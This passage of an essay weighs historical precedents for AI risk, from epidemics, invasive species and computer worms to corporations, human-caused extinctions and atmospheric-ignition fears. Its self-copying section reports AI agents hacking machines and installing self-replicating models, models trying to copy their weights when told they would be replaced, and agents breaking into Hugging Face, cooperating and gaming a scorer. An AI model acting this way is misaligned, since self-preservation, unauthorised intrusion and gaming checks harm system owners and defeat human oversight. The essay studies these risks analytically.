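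Mathematicians model that chance as a branching process, in which each copy independently produces a random number of new copies, and each of those does the same. Let *q* be the probability that the line started by a single copy eventually dies out. If that copy produces *k* others, all *k* of their lines must die out too, which has probability *q*^*k*. If the number of new copies follows a Poisson distribution, averaging over *k* gives

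q = e^(−R(1 − q)).

When R is 1.5, the solution is about 0.42. Over half of that comes from the first step, because 22 percent of copies produce no others.

| R | One introduction dies out | Ten independent introductions all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 82% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 20% | About 1 in 8 million |

At an R of 1.5, one introduction often fails, but the probability that ten all fail is only about 0.0002. Failures are more common if a few copies produce most of the new ones. Under a geometric distribution, which is more uneven, two-thirds of introductions die out at the same R.

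One failed introduction is therefore weak evidence that something cannot spread. Failure is certain if R is below 1, but it also happens 42 percent of the time if R is 1.5, so one failure favours the lower value by only 2.4 to 1. Five failures in a row would favour it by about 80 to 1 if R was the same each time, which it probably would not be for AI systems that improve every few months.

### Influenza and myxomatosis

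The branching process assumes an endless supply of new hosts. In a real epidemic, R falls as people become immune. If R starts at 2, it reaches 1 when half the people a patient would have infected are immune, and new cases then begin to decline. People also lower R by avoiding one another.

The 1918 influenza pandemic infected about a third of the world's population and killed perhaps 50 million people, although estimates range from 17 million to 100 million. It subsided as more people became immune, but descendants of the virus circulated for decades as seasonal flu.

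A pathogen can also change while it spreads. In 1950 Australian authorities released the myxoma virus to kill invasive European rabbits. In its natural South American host, the virus causes a mostly harmless skin tumour, but it killed an estimated 99.8 percent of the European rabbits it infected. According to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, the virus spread across the rabbits' entire Australian range within five years.

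By then the virus had become less deadly. Within two years of its release, strains that killed 90 to 99 percent of infected rabbits had become the most common. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* gives a range of 60 to 95 percent for the weakened strains that came to dominate. Mosquitoes pick up the virus from sores on a rabbit's skin, so a rabbit that takes longer to die passes it to more mosquitoes. But as *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* explains, rabbits' immune systems could control the mildest strains, so moderately weakened ones spread best. Much the same happened in Europe after someone released another strain in France.

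Meanwhile, the rabbits were evolving resistance. A strain that kills 90 percent leaves fifty times as many survivors as one that kills 99.8 percent, and those survivors bred. The virus adapted in turn. Some strains from the 1990s killed laboratory rabbits, which had not inherited the resistance, faster than the original virus had.

Rabbits survived in Australia even though people had chosen a virus that killed nearly every rabbit it infected, and kept releasing it. An optimist can cite this, but the virus remained harmful. Selection favoured the strains that spread best, and these were milder only to the extent that mildness helped them spread.

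### The tens rule and its critics

Biologists have tried to estimate a base rate for species that people move to new places. The British ecologist Mark Williamson proposed the tens rule, which predicts that about one in ten introduced species will establish itself in the wild and about one in ten of those will become a pest, or about one in a hundred overall.

The rule has done badly in tests. Williamson allowed for a range of 5 to 20 percent at each step, but only 28 percent of the 74 tests reviewed in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining* (Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues, 2012) supported it. Vertebrates fit it worst. *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005) examined the freshwater fish, mammals and birds that people had moved between the two continents. About half of the introduced species established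 themselves and about half of those spread, so roughly one in four introduced species spread, where the rule predicts one in a hundred. In a later worldwide study by Jeschke, summarized in the blog post *Mammals better invaders than birds*, 79 percent of introduced mammals established themselves and 63 percent of those became invasive, which is about half of all introduced mammals.

Plants come closer to the rule, but their rates vary widely. *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (Pfadenhauer and Bradley, 2024) found that between 7.2 and 33.8 percent of established foreign plant species did harm, depending on the place. Islands had higher rates than mainlands.

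All such rates depend on when people count and what they notice. Of 7,866 ornamental plants grown in Hawaii between 1840 and 1999, 5.3 percent had spread into the wild. But *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders* (Schmidt and Drake 2011) reports that the share was 31 percent among species introduced more than 80 years earlier. A count made soon after introduction can therefore make a group of species look much safer than it is. But *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* notes that in most cases nobody knows about the introductions that failed, and leaving them out makes the success rate look too high.

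Because companies release AI on purpose, deliberate introductions of species are a better precedent. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* examines organisms that people introduced to attack weeds. They became established 61 percent of the time, partly because people released them in large numbers, as the branching process would predict. About 8 percent affected plants they were not supposed to attack, and 0.8 percent caused those plants moderate to massive harm. Choosing organisms for a purpose did not prevent all accidents, though serious ones were rare.

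Jeschke and colleagues also tested explanations of why invasions succeed. One is the "novel weapons" hypothesis, that an invader gains an advantage from a trait the local species have never encountered, such as a poison. Of 23 tests, 74 percent supported it. This is some evidence that novelty can make an invader more dangerous, and that forecasters should examine how a newcomer will interact with its surroundings. But all 23 tests involved land plants, and later studies supported the hypothesis less often than early ones. The 74 percent is also not directly comparable with the figure for the tens rule, which is easier to contradict because it predicts a number.

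An invasion usually slows when the species runs out of suitable habitat or meets enough predators, competitors and diseases. By then, the species is often too widespread to remove.

### Three computer worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself between computers over a network. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released one on the Internet, which then connected just over 60,000 computers. According to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the worm infected up to 6,000 of them within hours. It kept copying itself until machines slowed down or stopped working. University experts removed it from most sites within two days, and it did no permanent damage. However, GAO warned that a few changes could have made it far more harmful.

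The Slammer worm of January 2003 spread too fast for people to react. Each infected machine sent copies to random Internet addresses. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that each machine sent about 4,000 copies a second on average at first, and counted about 75,000 infected machines. If only those machines were vulnerable, about one copy in 57,000 would reach a vulnerable machine, because there are some 4.3 billion possible addresses. An infected machine would then find a new victim about every 14 seconds, and the total would double about every 10 seconds. The same researchers measured a doubling time of 8.5 seconds in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). More than 75,000 machines were probably vulnerable, which would help explain the difference.

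Slammer infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many network operators began blocking its traffic within an hour, but by then it had almost nothing left to infect. The worm contained no instructions to do damage, yet its traffic overloaded networks, disabled cash machines and led to cancelled flights. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that Slammer exploited about six months earlier, but many owners hadn't installed it.

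Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, lasted much longer. It infected millions of Windows computers and disrupted some hospitals and military networks. Infected machines checked a changing list of web addresses for new instructions. In 2009 a coalition of companies and researchers took control of those addresses, which stopped the worm's creators from using it but left it on the machines. Six years later, nearly a million computers were still infected.

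The three worms stopped growing for different reasons. Experts removed the Morris worm, Slammer ran out of network capacity and new victims, and Conficker lost contact with its authors while its victims slowly repaired or replaced their computers. Moore and colleagues worried about a worm that would spread as fast as Slammer and then stop sending copies. If Slammer had stopped after ten minutes, people might have taken days to identify the attack and never found many of the infected machines.

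### How well AI systems can copy themselves

A language model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and a suitable computer can run the model. To copy itself, an AI system must get access to another computer, transfer the weights and the program that lets the model act to it, and run them.

The UK AI Security Institute built a set of tests called RepliBench for the skills an AI would need to copy itself, such as buying computing power or passing a bank's identity checks. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of the 20 tests. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. These were simplified tasks in controlled settings. The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves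 on new machines and stay there. The institute judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing.

In May 2026, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported a test of the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told AI agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and set up a working copy of a model there. The table excludes runs in which the agent refused.

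| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

None of these models copied itself, because the researchers did not have the models' weights. The agents instead installed a version of Qwen, a Chinese model whose weights are public. Qwen models did copy themselves, and the best succeeded in 33 percent of runs. In one trial, a Qwen model spread from one machine to three others in turn, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. It had no human help after the first instruction.

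In the branching process, these percentages help determine R, which is the number of attempts a copy makes before someone removes it, multiplied by its chance of success each time. At 33 percent, a copy would need just over three attempts on average to keep R above 1. At 6 percent, the rate for the third link in one set of chains, it would need about 17. A copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make in the tests, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organizations to detect an intrusion, so a copy might have time for many attempts.

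It would also need targets, however. The agents knew where to find the test machines, which had none of the usual defences and had the powerful processors that a large model needs. Few machines on the Internet have such processors. Air and colleagues think finding suitable targets is probably the main obstacle to spreading in the wild, though they did not test this. Their results show that agents can complete the sequence, but not that R would be above 1 outside the laboratory.

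Whether AI systems would try to spread is a separate question. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts. Air and colleagues cite experiments in which models did try to copy their weights, usually after researchers pressured them, for example by telling them they would be replaced. A person could also order an AI system to spread, as people did with all three worms. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI no longer treat autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards.

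### What carries over to AI

Size is the clearest difference between an AI model and a worm. Slammer was 376 bytes long, while the weights of the largest Qwen model in the Palisade tests took up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times as much. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues that the computing power current models need would make their spread hard to hide. He adds that better hardware and algorithms may change this, and smaller models can already do some things that only large ones could do before.

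AI models can also make exact copies of themselves. A copied file of weights has no mutations, so an AI that spread this way would not evolve to become milder, as the myxoma virus did, or to get around people's defences. Hintze tried other methods of reproduction that do allow mutations. In one, a small model writes a program that trains a new model to write the same program. About 70 percent of the offspring were exact copies, and in the simplest version every mutation was fatal. Five of nine leading AI models could write a self-replicating program of this kind. But such a program reproduces only a tiny model. A large model that tried to teach its abilities to a successor would need days of computing and would pass on only part of its knowledge.

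An AI agent doesn't need mutations to adapt, though, because it can change its methods when one fails. Every copy of Slammer repeated its author's mistakes in the code that chose targets. In the Palisade tests, agents varied how they transferred and set up the model, which would make it harder for defenders to look for a fixed pattern.

Copies of an AI may also work together, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, whereas Slammer's copies competed for network capacity and slowed their spread. But identical AI copies are likely to make the same mistakes, as many of those agents did about the scorer, so defenders who find a weakness in one copy may be able to use it against all of them.

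Defenders can use AI too, which could let them search their own systems for flaws and respond within seconds. Past defences were slower. Rabbits became resistant only as survivors bred over many generations, and Slammer had finished spreading before network operators could act. Defenders also control most of the large computers that a spreading AI would need. But as Slammer showed, a repair doesn't protect a machine until someone installs it, which limits the advantage of finding flaws quickly.

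### The base rate for self-copying

Self-copying therefore has precedents, even if none of them combines it with agency and superhuman ability. Its history is less reassuring than that of feared technologies. The share of introduced species that became pests or invaders ranges from about one in a hundred, by the tens rule, to one in two for mammals.

The number of introductions matters as much as the rate at which they produce pests. If each has a 1 percent chance of producing a pest, a hundred independent introductions have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one. Similarly, if many people and companies run AI systems that can copy themselves, each release is a separate chance for one to spread. A list of technologies that counts AI as a single entry leaves out these repeated chances.

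Most introduced species do little harm, but a few do enormous harm, as with other fat-tailed risks. The brown tree snake reached Guam around the end of the Second World War, probably as a stowaway on a ship, and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds, which had evolved without such a predator. A fungus that people have spread around the world has probably helped to drive dozens of amphibian species extinct, but no pathogen, invasive species or computer worm has done this to humans.

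The "became a pest" percentages therefore bear on whether people could still remove a system once it had begun to spread. Catastrophe is a later step, and the percentages are not a base rate for it. Conficker's creators lost control of their worm within months, yet years of effort did not remove every copy. An AI that had spread as widely could be just as hard to remove, but the harm it did would depend on what the remaining copies could do.

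## Superhuman ability: organisations and the human species as precedents

States and companies do things that no single person could, such as running a tax system, building an airliner or fighting a world war. Optimists conclude that people already know how to live with agents far more capable than themselves. Pessimists cite a different precedent, what happened to other species after humans arrived.

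### Three ways to outdo a human mind

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguished three forms of superhuman intelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, summarizes them:

- A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and does best at tasks that split into parallel parts.
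- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all.

A large enough advantage in speed can look like an advantage in quality. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. A person could in principle follow its program by hand, but at one position a second they would need about 1,100 years to get through three minutes of its calculations.

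Companies come closest to the collective form of superintelligence, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*. A company can design every part of a smartphone, but no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute. Bostrom reserved "collective superintelligence" for groups much more powerful than any that exist today, so a company qualifies only in a weaker sense.

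### Are organizations agents?

The novelist Charlie Stross calls corporations "slow AIs." According to Boing Boing (2017), he thinks they show what happens when people build machines that put one kind of growth ahead of every moral consideration. He suspects that technology billionaires who dread runaway AI are really afraid of the businesses they nominally control. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* adds that he wants economists and technologists to use the history of corporations as a template for thinking about AI.

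Christian List, whose work with Philip Pettit supplied the three conditions for agency used earlier, thinks this is more than a metaphor. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he points out that economists explain the behaviour of firms, and political scientists the behaviour of states, by attributing beliefs and goals to them. He argues that if the best explanation of something's behaviour has to treat it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one. This doesn't apply to pedestrians on a street, or even to workers on strike, who act together without forming a new agent.

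A group can also hold a view that none of its members holds. Suppose a company has a rule that it will launch a product if the board finds that customers want it, the company can afford it and the product is safe. The three directors vote on each question separately.

| | Wanted? | Affordable? | Safe? | Should we launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
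| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the rules |

The company launches a product even though every director thinks it should not. In practice the directors would probably notice and vote on the launch itself, but in a large organization the people who answer the separate questions may never meet. List describes organizations as AI systems that run on people instead of electronics.

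Other scholars deny that organizations have goals of their own. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare AI models with markets and bureaucracies, which compress huge amounts of information into something people can use, such as a price. They argue that people describe these systems as agents because stories about characters are easier to follow. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, which continues this work, says that markets and bureaucracies lack "anything that can reasonably be described as intentionality." List's argument does not cover markets, which are not organized groups, so the disagreement is about firms and states. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, questions List and Pettit's account by contrasting it with research on how individuals learned to coordinate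 their intentions.

This disagreement matters less to the argument from history than it might seem, because people have lived for centuries with systems that do what no individual can. A system can also do harm without having goals. Farrell and colleagues argue, for example, that central banks helped cause the 2008 financial crisis by reducing the economy to a few key variables and paying little attention to the housing market.

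But their comparison has become less convincing for AI agents. In March 2025 they judged that AI systems were very far from matching the human ability to act on a changing world and revise beliefs as evidence comes in. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 acted on other companies' computers and switched methods when one failed, which prices and library catalogues don't do.

### What 5,154 physicists and 50,000 chess players could do

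In 2015 two teams at the Large Hadron Collider published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass in a paper with 5,154 authors. If each had contributed only one year of work, a single physicist would have needed more than five thousand years to do it all. Nobody could have mastered all the necessary skills, from building magnets to analysing collisions, so each author had to trust the others for most of the evidence.

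A 1999 chess game shows the limits of such cooperation. Kasparov played over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who chose their moves by vote. They had a day or more to discuss each move, with advice from four talented young players and help from grandmasters and chess software. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

The crowd did play far better than its typical member. Its tenth move was new to recorded chess, many commentators thought it stood at least equal for part of the game, and Kasparov wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game. Good organization seems to have helped, because Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an internet crowd three years earlier. This time Irina Krush, one of the advisers, collected everyone's analysis, and the voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.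 One game can't show how well crowds play in general, and Kasparov sometimes consulted two other players. But the crowd lost despite having tens of thousands of members, whereas Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov two years before.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, explains why adding people helps so little with such tasks. In Miles's *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, each person proposes one idea, and the group uses the best. Idea quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The table shows the average quality of the best idea.

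| People in the group | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 8 billion | about 228 |

Miles quotes lower figures from his own simulation, such as 135 for a thousand people, which would fit a standard deviation of about 10. Either way, each further improvement takes many more people. He thinks even this model overstates what companies can do, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and someone has to recognize the best one. In 2016, for example, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake but that proved decisive. A committee of Go players would probably have rejected it.

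AISafety.info makes a similar point about physics, guessing that ten thousand average physicists working together would have failed to invent Einstein's theory of general relativity. A reader replied on the site that a sufficiently clever organization of ordinary minds might match a deeper one. The history of relativity gives this reply some support, since Einstein relied on geometry that Bernhard Riemann and others had worked out decades earlier. Over generations, a scientific community can reach results that were beyond any of its members at the start. Its advantage over individuals is therefore uneven, and greatest where people can divide the work.

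### Members, speed and copies

Critics of the comparison emphasize that organizations consist of people. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, part of an online reference work on AI safety, observes that even a ruthless tobacco company employs people who would refuse to help kill everyone, themselves included. An executive may also avoid a profitable crime for fear of prison. One person's refusal mattered in September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system indicated incoming American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

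But organizations don't need the willing consent of everyone they use. Runciman's *The Handover* (2023), which treats states and corporations as forerunners of AI, gives the example of the migrant workers who built the stadiums for the 2022 World Cup in Qatar. They were underpaid and had no union, and their employers showed little regard for their safety. States have also conscripted soldiers and forced prisoners to work. Members can also fail to object because each sees only a small part of what the organization is doing, like the directors who vote on separate questions.

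These replies weaken the objection but do not remove it. An organization can act only if some of its members do, however it recruits them. List notes that a group agent is made up of people, whereas an AI system is only created by them and may need little or no human input once it is running. A few of the agents in the Hugging Face attack refused to take part, but the people responsible for the agents did not know what was happening, so those people had no chance to object as Petrov did.

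Speed is a clearer difference. Miles separates throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, from latency, the time it takes to respond to any one thing. Hiring more people raises a company's throughput but can't make it react faster than its members think. Even the gain in throughput has a limit, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If a share *s* of a task has to happen one step after another, *N* workers can finish it at most

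1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

times as fast as one. When *s* is 10 percent, a thousand workers are 9.9 times as fast as one, and a million are still not quite 10 times as fast. A machine that thinks faster also shortens the steps that have to happen in order. Miles believes that the slowness of companies is a large part of what makes them controllable, because even governments can sometimes react in time.

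People can copy organisations, but no two are identical. Runciman thinks modern states and companies spread across the world because people could copy their basic design almost anywhere, and he cites Denmark and South Korea as prosperous states with little else in common. But a company that opens a new branch has to recruit and train people who may leave, disagree or misunderstand their instructions, whereas a copied AI model has exactly the same abilities as the original.

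An optimist may reply that the precedent only needs to be close, and that companies are becoming more like AI as they use more of it. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* counts an organization's information technology as part of the organization. On that definition, an AI company that assigns research to thousands of agents is itself one superhuman agent with a growing share of electronic parts. This makes the comparison closer, but it makes the record of older companies less useful, because their members were not fast and could not be in ten thousand places at once.

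### Why organizations have not ended humanity

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who led the research on technological jumps, uses organizations to test the case for catastrophe from superhuman AI systems that pursue goals. Organizations already fit much of that description. In her account, they seek power, and their goals differ from humanity's but overlap enough that many people want them to exist. Humans have been able to manage the problems they cause. If the reasoning about AI would also have predicted that organizations would destroy humanity, it must be flawed or depend on a feature that organizations lack.

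*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies that she chose the wrong organisations. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company, and we should expect the greatest danger from the most powerful agents. States also built nuclear weapons that could kill a large part of humanity, so their record looks more like a narrow escape. Still, even the most powerful states have not caused human extinction.

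Some organisations have done enormous harm. Britain's East India Company began as a trading firm and gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765. It kept collecting them through a famine that began in 1769 and killed millions, perhaps as many as ten million. By about 1800 it had a private army of some 200,000 men. Parliament had the legal power to control the company and passed its first major law to regulate it in 1773, but did not end its rule in India until 85 years later, in 1858, after a great rebellion.

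Totalitarian states were deadlier. In China between 1959 and 1961, local officials reported harvests that did not exist, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. Nazi Germany murdered six million Jews and stopped only when other states defeated it in war. Law restrained neither government, because each controlled the courts.

In many other cases, law and competition did work. Farrell and colleagues mention libel law, deposit insurance and the American regulator of financial markets as institutions that tempered earlier social technologies, and stress that such institutions took long and deliberate effort to build. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* calls corporations sociopaths that have done great damage, but also "a great force for good in the world," because they compete to provide useful goods. Runciman credits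 modern states and companies with what he calls the "First Singularity," a transformation in which life expectancy more than doubled. A notice of one of his lectures, TUM's *Digital Democracies Lecture Series hosts David Runciman* (2024), says that societies must take the checks they placed on governments and corporations and adapt them to AI.

Those checks worked because organizations acted slowly enough for others to respond, needed people who could refuse, and had rivals of similar strength. Superhuman AI could weaken the first two conditions, for the reasons already given. Whether the third holds depends on how AI develops. Arbital warns that one AI project could turn a two-month lead into an overwhelming advantage if its system began to improve itself at machine speed. If several systems of similar ability exist instead, they might restrain one another as states do, or cooperate, as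 the agents in the Hugging Face attack did.

Optimists can therefore use the precedent to show that greater ability does not by itself lead to extinction, while pessimists can use it to show that people may create a powerful agent for their own benefit and then need decades, or a world war, to bring it under control. Arbital rejects the inference that superintelligence must be harmless because it has a precedent, and it is equally wrong to infer from the East India Company that AI will be lethal.

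### Humans among other animals

The pessimists' own precedent, the human species, avoids some of these difficulties because it included no mammoths who could refuse to hunt other mammoths. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the worry the "gorilla problem." Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide.

The best evidence comes from the disappearance of most of the world's largest land animals over roughly the last 50,000 years. In Australia, the Americas and Madagascar, large species died out at widely different times, in each case after people arrived. In 2014, Christopher Sandom and colleagues tested the connection worldwide by mapping every mammal species of at least ten kilograms that went extinct globally or on a continent between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. They found that losses were heaviest where large animals had no earlier experience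 of humans or their close relatives, and that changes in climate had at most a weak effect, only in Eurasia.

New Zealand is the clearest case. People settled there around 1300, and all nine species of moa, giant flightless birds, were extinct within about two centuries, although the climate had changed little. In the Caribbean, ground sloths outlived those on the American mainland by about six thousand years, then disappeared around the time people reached the islands. A warming climate at the end of the ice age would have affected the islands and the mainland at the same time.

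Hunters could have done all this without intending or even noticing it. In 2001 the palaeontologist John Alroy simulated the arrival of people in North America, assuming that their numbers grew slowly and that they hunted whatever they came across. The simulation correctly predicted survival or extinction for 32 of 41 large plant-eating species. Large animals breed so slowly that even modest hunting can kill them faster than they reproduce.

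The rival explanation is that climate change killed many of these animals. It is most plausible in North America, where the extinctions happened near the end of the last ice age, as temperatures changed sharply and people spread. In 2021 Mathew Stewart and colleagues used radiocarbon dates to estimate changes in the numbers of people and large animals there. The animals' decline correlated with temperature but not with the growth of the human population. Mammoths on Wrangel Island, in the Arctic, seem to have died out about 4,000 years ago, before people arrived.

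But many of the same North American species had survived earlier swings between cold and warm periods without people present. Radiocarbon dates also measure population only indirectly, and in Alroy's simulation a small number of hunters was enough to cause the extinctions. The evidence therefore points to humans as the main cause on islands and probably a major one on most continents, often together with a changing climate. A pessimist doesn't need humans to be the only cause, but the share of extinctions that people caused is lower than the share that followed their arrival.

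It is less clear which human ability was responsible. Farrell and colleagues suggest that people succeeded largely because they learn from one another, whereas Bostrom gives more weight to the human brain itself. If Farrell and colleagues are right, the hunters were dangerous as a group with skills learned from others, and a lone genius would have posed little threat to a mammoth. For AI, that would make large numbers of cooperating agents more worrying than a single brilliant system.

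### The difference that design makes

The most important objection is that people design AI systems, whereas mammoths did not design humans. People choose what a system learns from, test it before release and can discard versions that behave badly. They did something similar when they bred wolves into dogs that mostly obey them. Humans could also survive without mammoths, but AI systems depend on people to run power stations and make computer chips, so a system that killed its makers too early would soon stop working.

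These differences affect how people displaced other species, so they are a good reason not to apply the extinction rates directly to AI. But they do not guarantee that people can control AI. Parliament and the Crown had given the East India Company its powers, and still struggled for decades to take them back. Agents that OpenAI had designed broke into Hugging Face. Dog breeders, by contrast, had thousands of years to correct their mistakes, and were always more intelligent than their dogs. AI's dependence on people may also shrink as machines do more of the work that keeps computers running.

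A pessimist who dismisses the optimist's historical record on the grounds that AI has no precedent cannot then cite the extinction of the mammoths as a precedent. She can consistently say that AI is unprecedented among technologies and that its closest precedent is the arrival of a new species. But she then accepts that cases from outside technology can be evidence, so she has to let the optimist cite states and companies on the same terms. She also faces Freitas-Groff's difficulty that the extinction rate depends heavily on which species one counts.

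Alternatively, she can use the human case only to show how displacement could happen. People probably exterminated the moa by hunting it for food, which is enough to refute the claim that a more capable agent must hate others to destroy them. But we can't tell from one case how often more capable agents destroy less capable ones.

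## What would put a risk outside every historical class

Agency, self-copying and superhuman ability all have precedents, though mostly outside technology. A pessimist can still say that the risk from AI as a whole has no precedent, and that we couldn't use any record of past events to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. This claim is much stronger than saying that AI differs from bombers and bicycles. To judge it, we need to know what a risk would have to be like for it to be true.

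### Four criteria

A forecaster with no record of a disaster can still look for past events that came about in the same way, measure the separate steps that would lead to the disaster, ask whether nature has already done the same thing, or ask what kept earlier harms small. These approaches suggest four criteria.

1. The harm would come through a mechanism absent from past cases.
2. The conditions that contained past harms are missing. Damage stayed local, people had time to respond and could learn from failures, and the cause did not adapt to their defences.
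3. Nobody can break the risk into steps that have frequencies of their own.
4. No natural process has already run the experiment.

A risk falls outside every historical class only if its mechanism is new, the steps leading to disaster have no measurable frequencies, and there has been no natural experiment. If the mechanism has operated before, a forecaster can count how often it led to disaster. If the steps have measurable frequencies, she can combine them. If the experiment has occurred naturally many times, its results provide a base rate.

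Missing containment weakens a base rate taken from harms that containment kept small. A record of factory explosions, for example, is weak evidence about an explosion that could spread from one factory to the next. But missing containment doesn't put a risk outside every historical class. The 1918 influenza virus spread worldwide and evolved, yet it belongs with other pandemics. A risk can also lack precedent even when its harm is contained. A chemical plant could use a process that nobody has ever tried, even if an accident could only burn down one building.

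Speed matters only because it affects how long people have to respond. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor infer from AI's gradual impact that AI is continuous with past technologies. The essay is right that this doesn't follow, because a new mechanism can take effect slowly.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The fusion would release more heat, which would fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere burned. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, his calculations reportedly indicated that this could happen.

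*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Edward Teller's colleagues responded to his concern that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to consult the physicist Arthur Compton, and they concluded that only experiments could rule the danger out. Hans Bethe, the laboratory's head of theory, estimated that the chance was very low. But by the time of the Trinity test in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

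A year after the test, Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument. They compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the hot air would lose energy as radiation. The reaction can spread only if the heating is faster. They deliberately exaggerated how often nuclei would fuse, and still found that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reaction, and found that fusion was less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed.

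In 1945 this risk met all three necessary criteria about as well as any risk has. No earlier explosive had split nuclei, neither lightning nor asteroid impacts heat air to millions of degrees, and the crucial step had no measured frequency. Physicists could still assess the risk, because the outcome depended on a balance of energy and they had tested the relevant laws elsewhere. So it is sometimes possible to assess a risk that belongs to no historical class.

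In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have abandoned the bomb if the chance of disaster had exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Bethe's later denial: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He was right about the physics, but by then he had decades of measurements and much larger explosions to go on. The 1946 report was less confident and called for more work because its argument was complex and had little experimental support. That caution was reasonable, since physicists in the same field later misjudged the yield of Castle Bravo.

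### Particle colliders and cosmic rays

Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that physicists had published no probability for this, although Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on the safety case, mentioned probabilities below 10^−40 at a conference. The article argues that the chance that such an estimate is wrong is far larger than the estimate itself.

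Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, provided the better evidence. They have been striking the Earth for billions of years, many with more energy than the collider can produce. The laboratory's 2008 safety review estimated that these collisions were already the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's entire programmes.

That comparison had a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, while one made by two beams meeting head-on might be slow enough for gravity to trap it. Mangano and the physicist Steven Giddings turned to white dwarfs, the remains of burnt-out stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. Astronomers can see white dwarfs that have survived for more than a billion years. These stars also avoid the selection effect that makes the Earth's own survival weak evidence,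 because we could still be here to notice if old white dwarfs were missing. A natural experiment is only as good as its match with the new case in the respects that affect the outcome. Physicists found such a match for colliders, so colliders were never outside every historical class.

Physicists had a second argument, that tiny black holes should evaporate almost instantly. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in the preprint of *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a second argument helps. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

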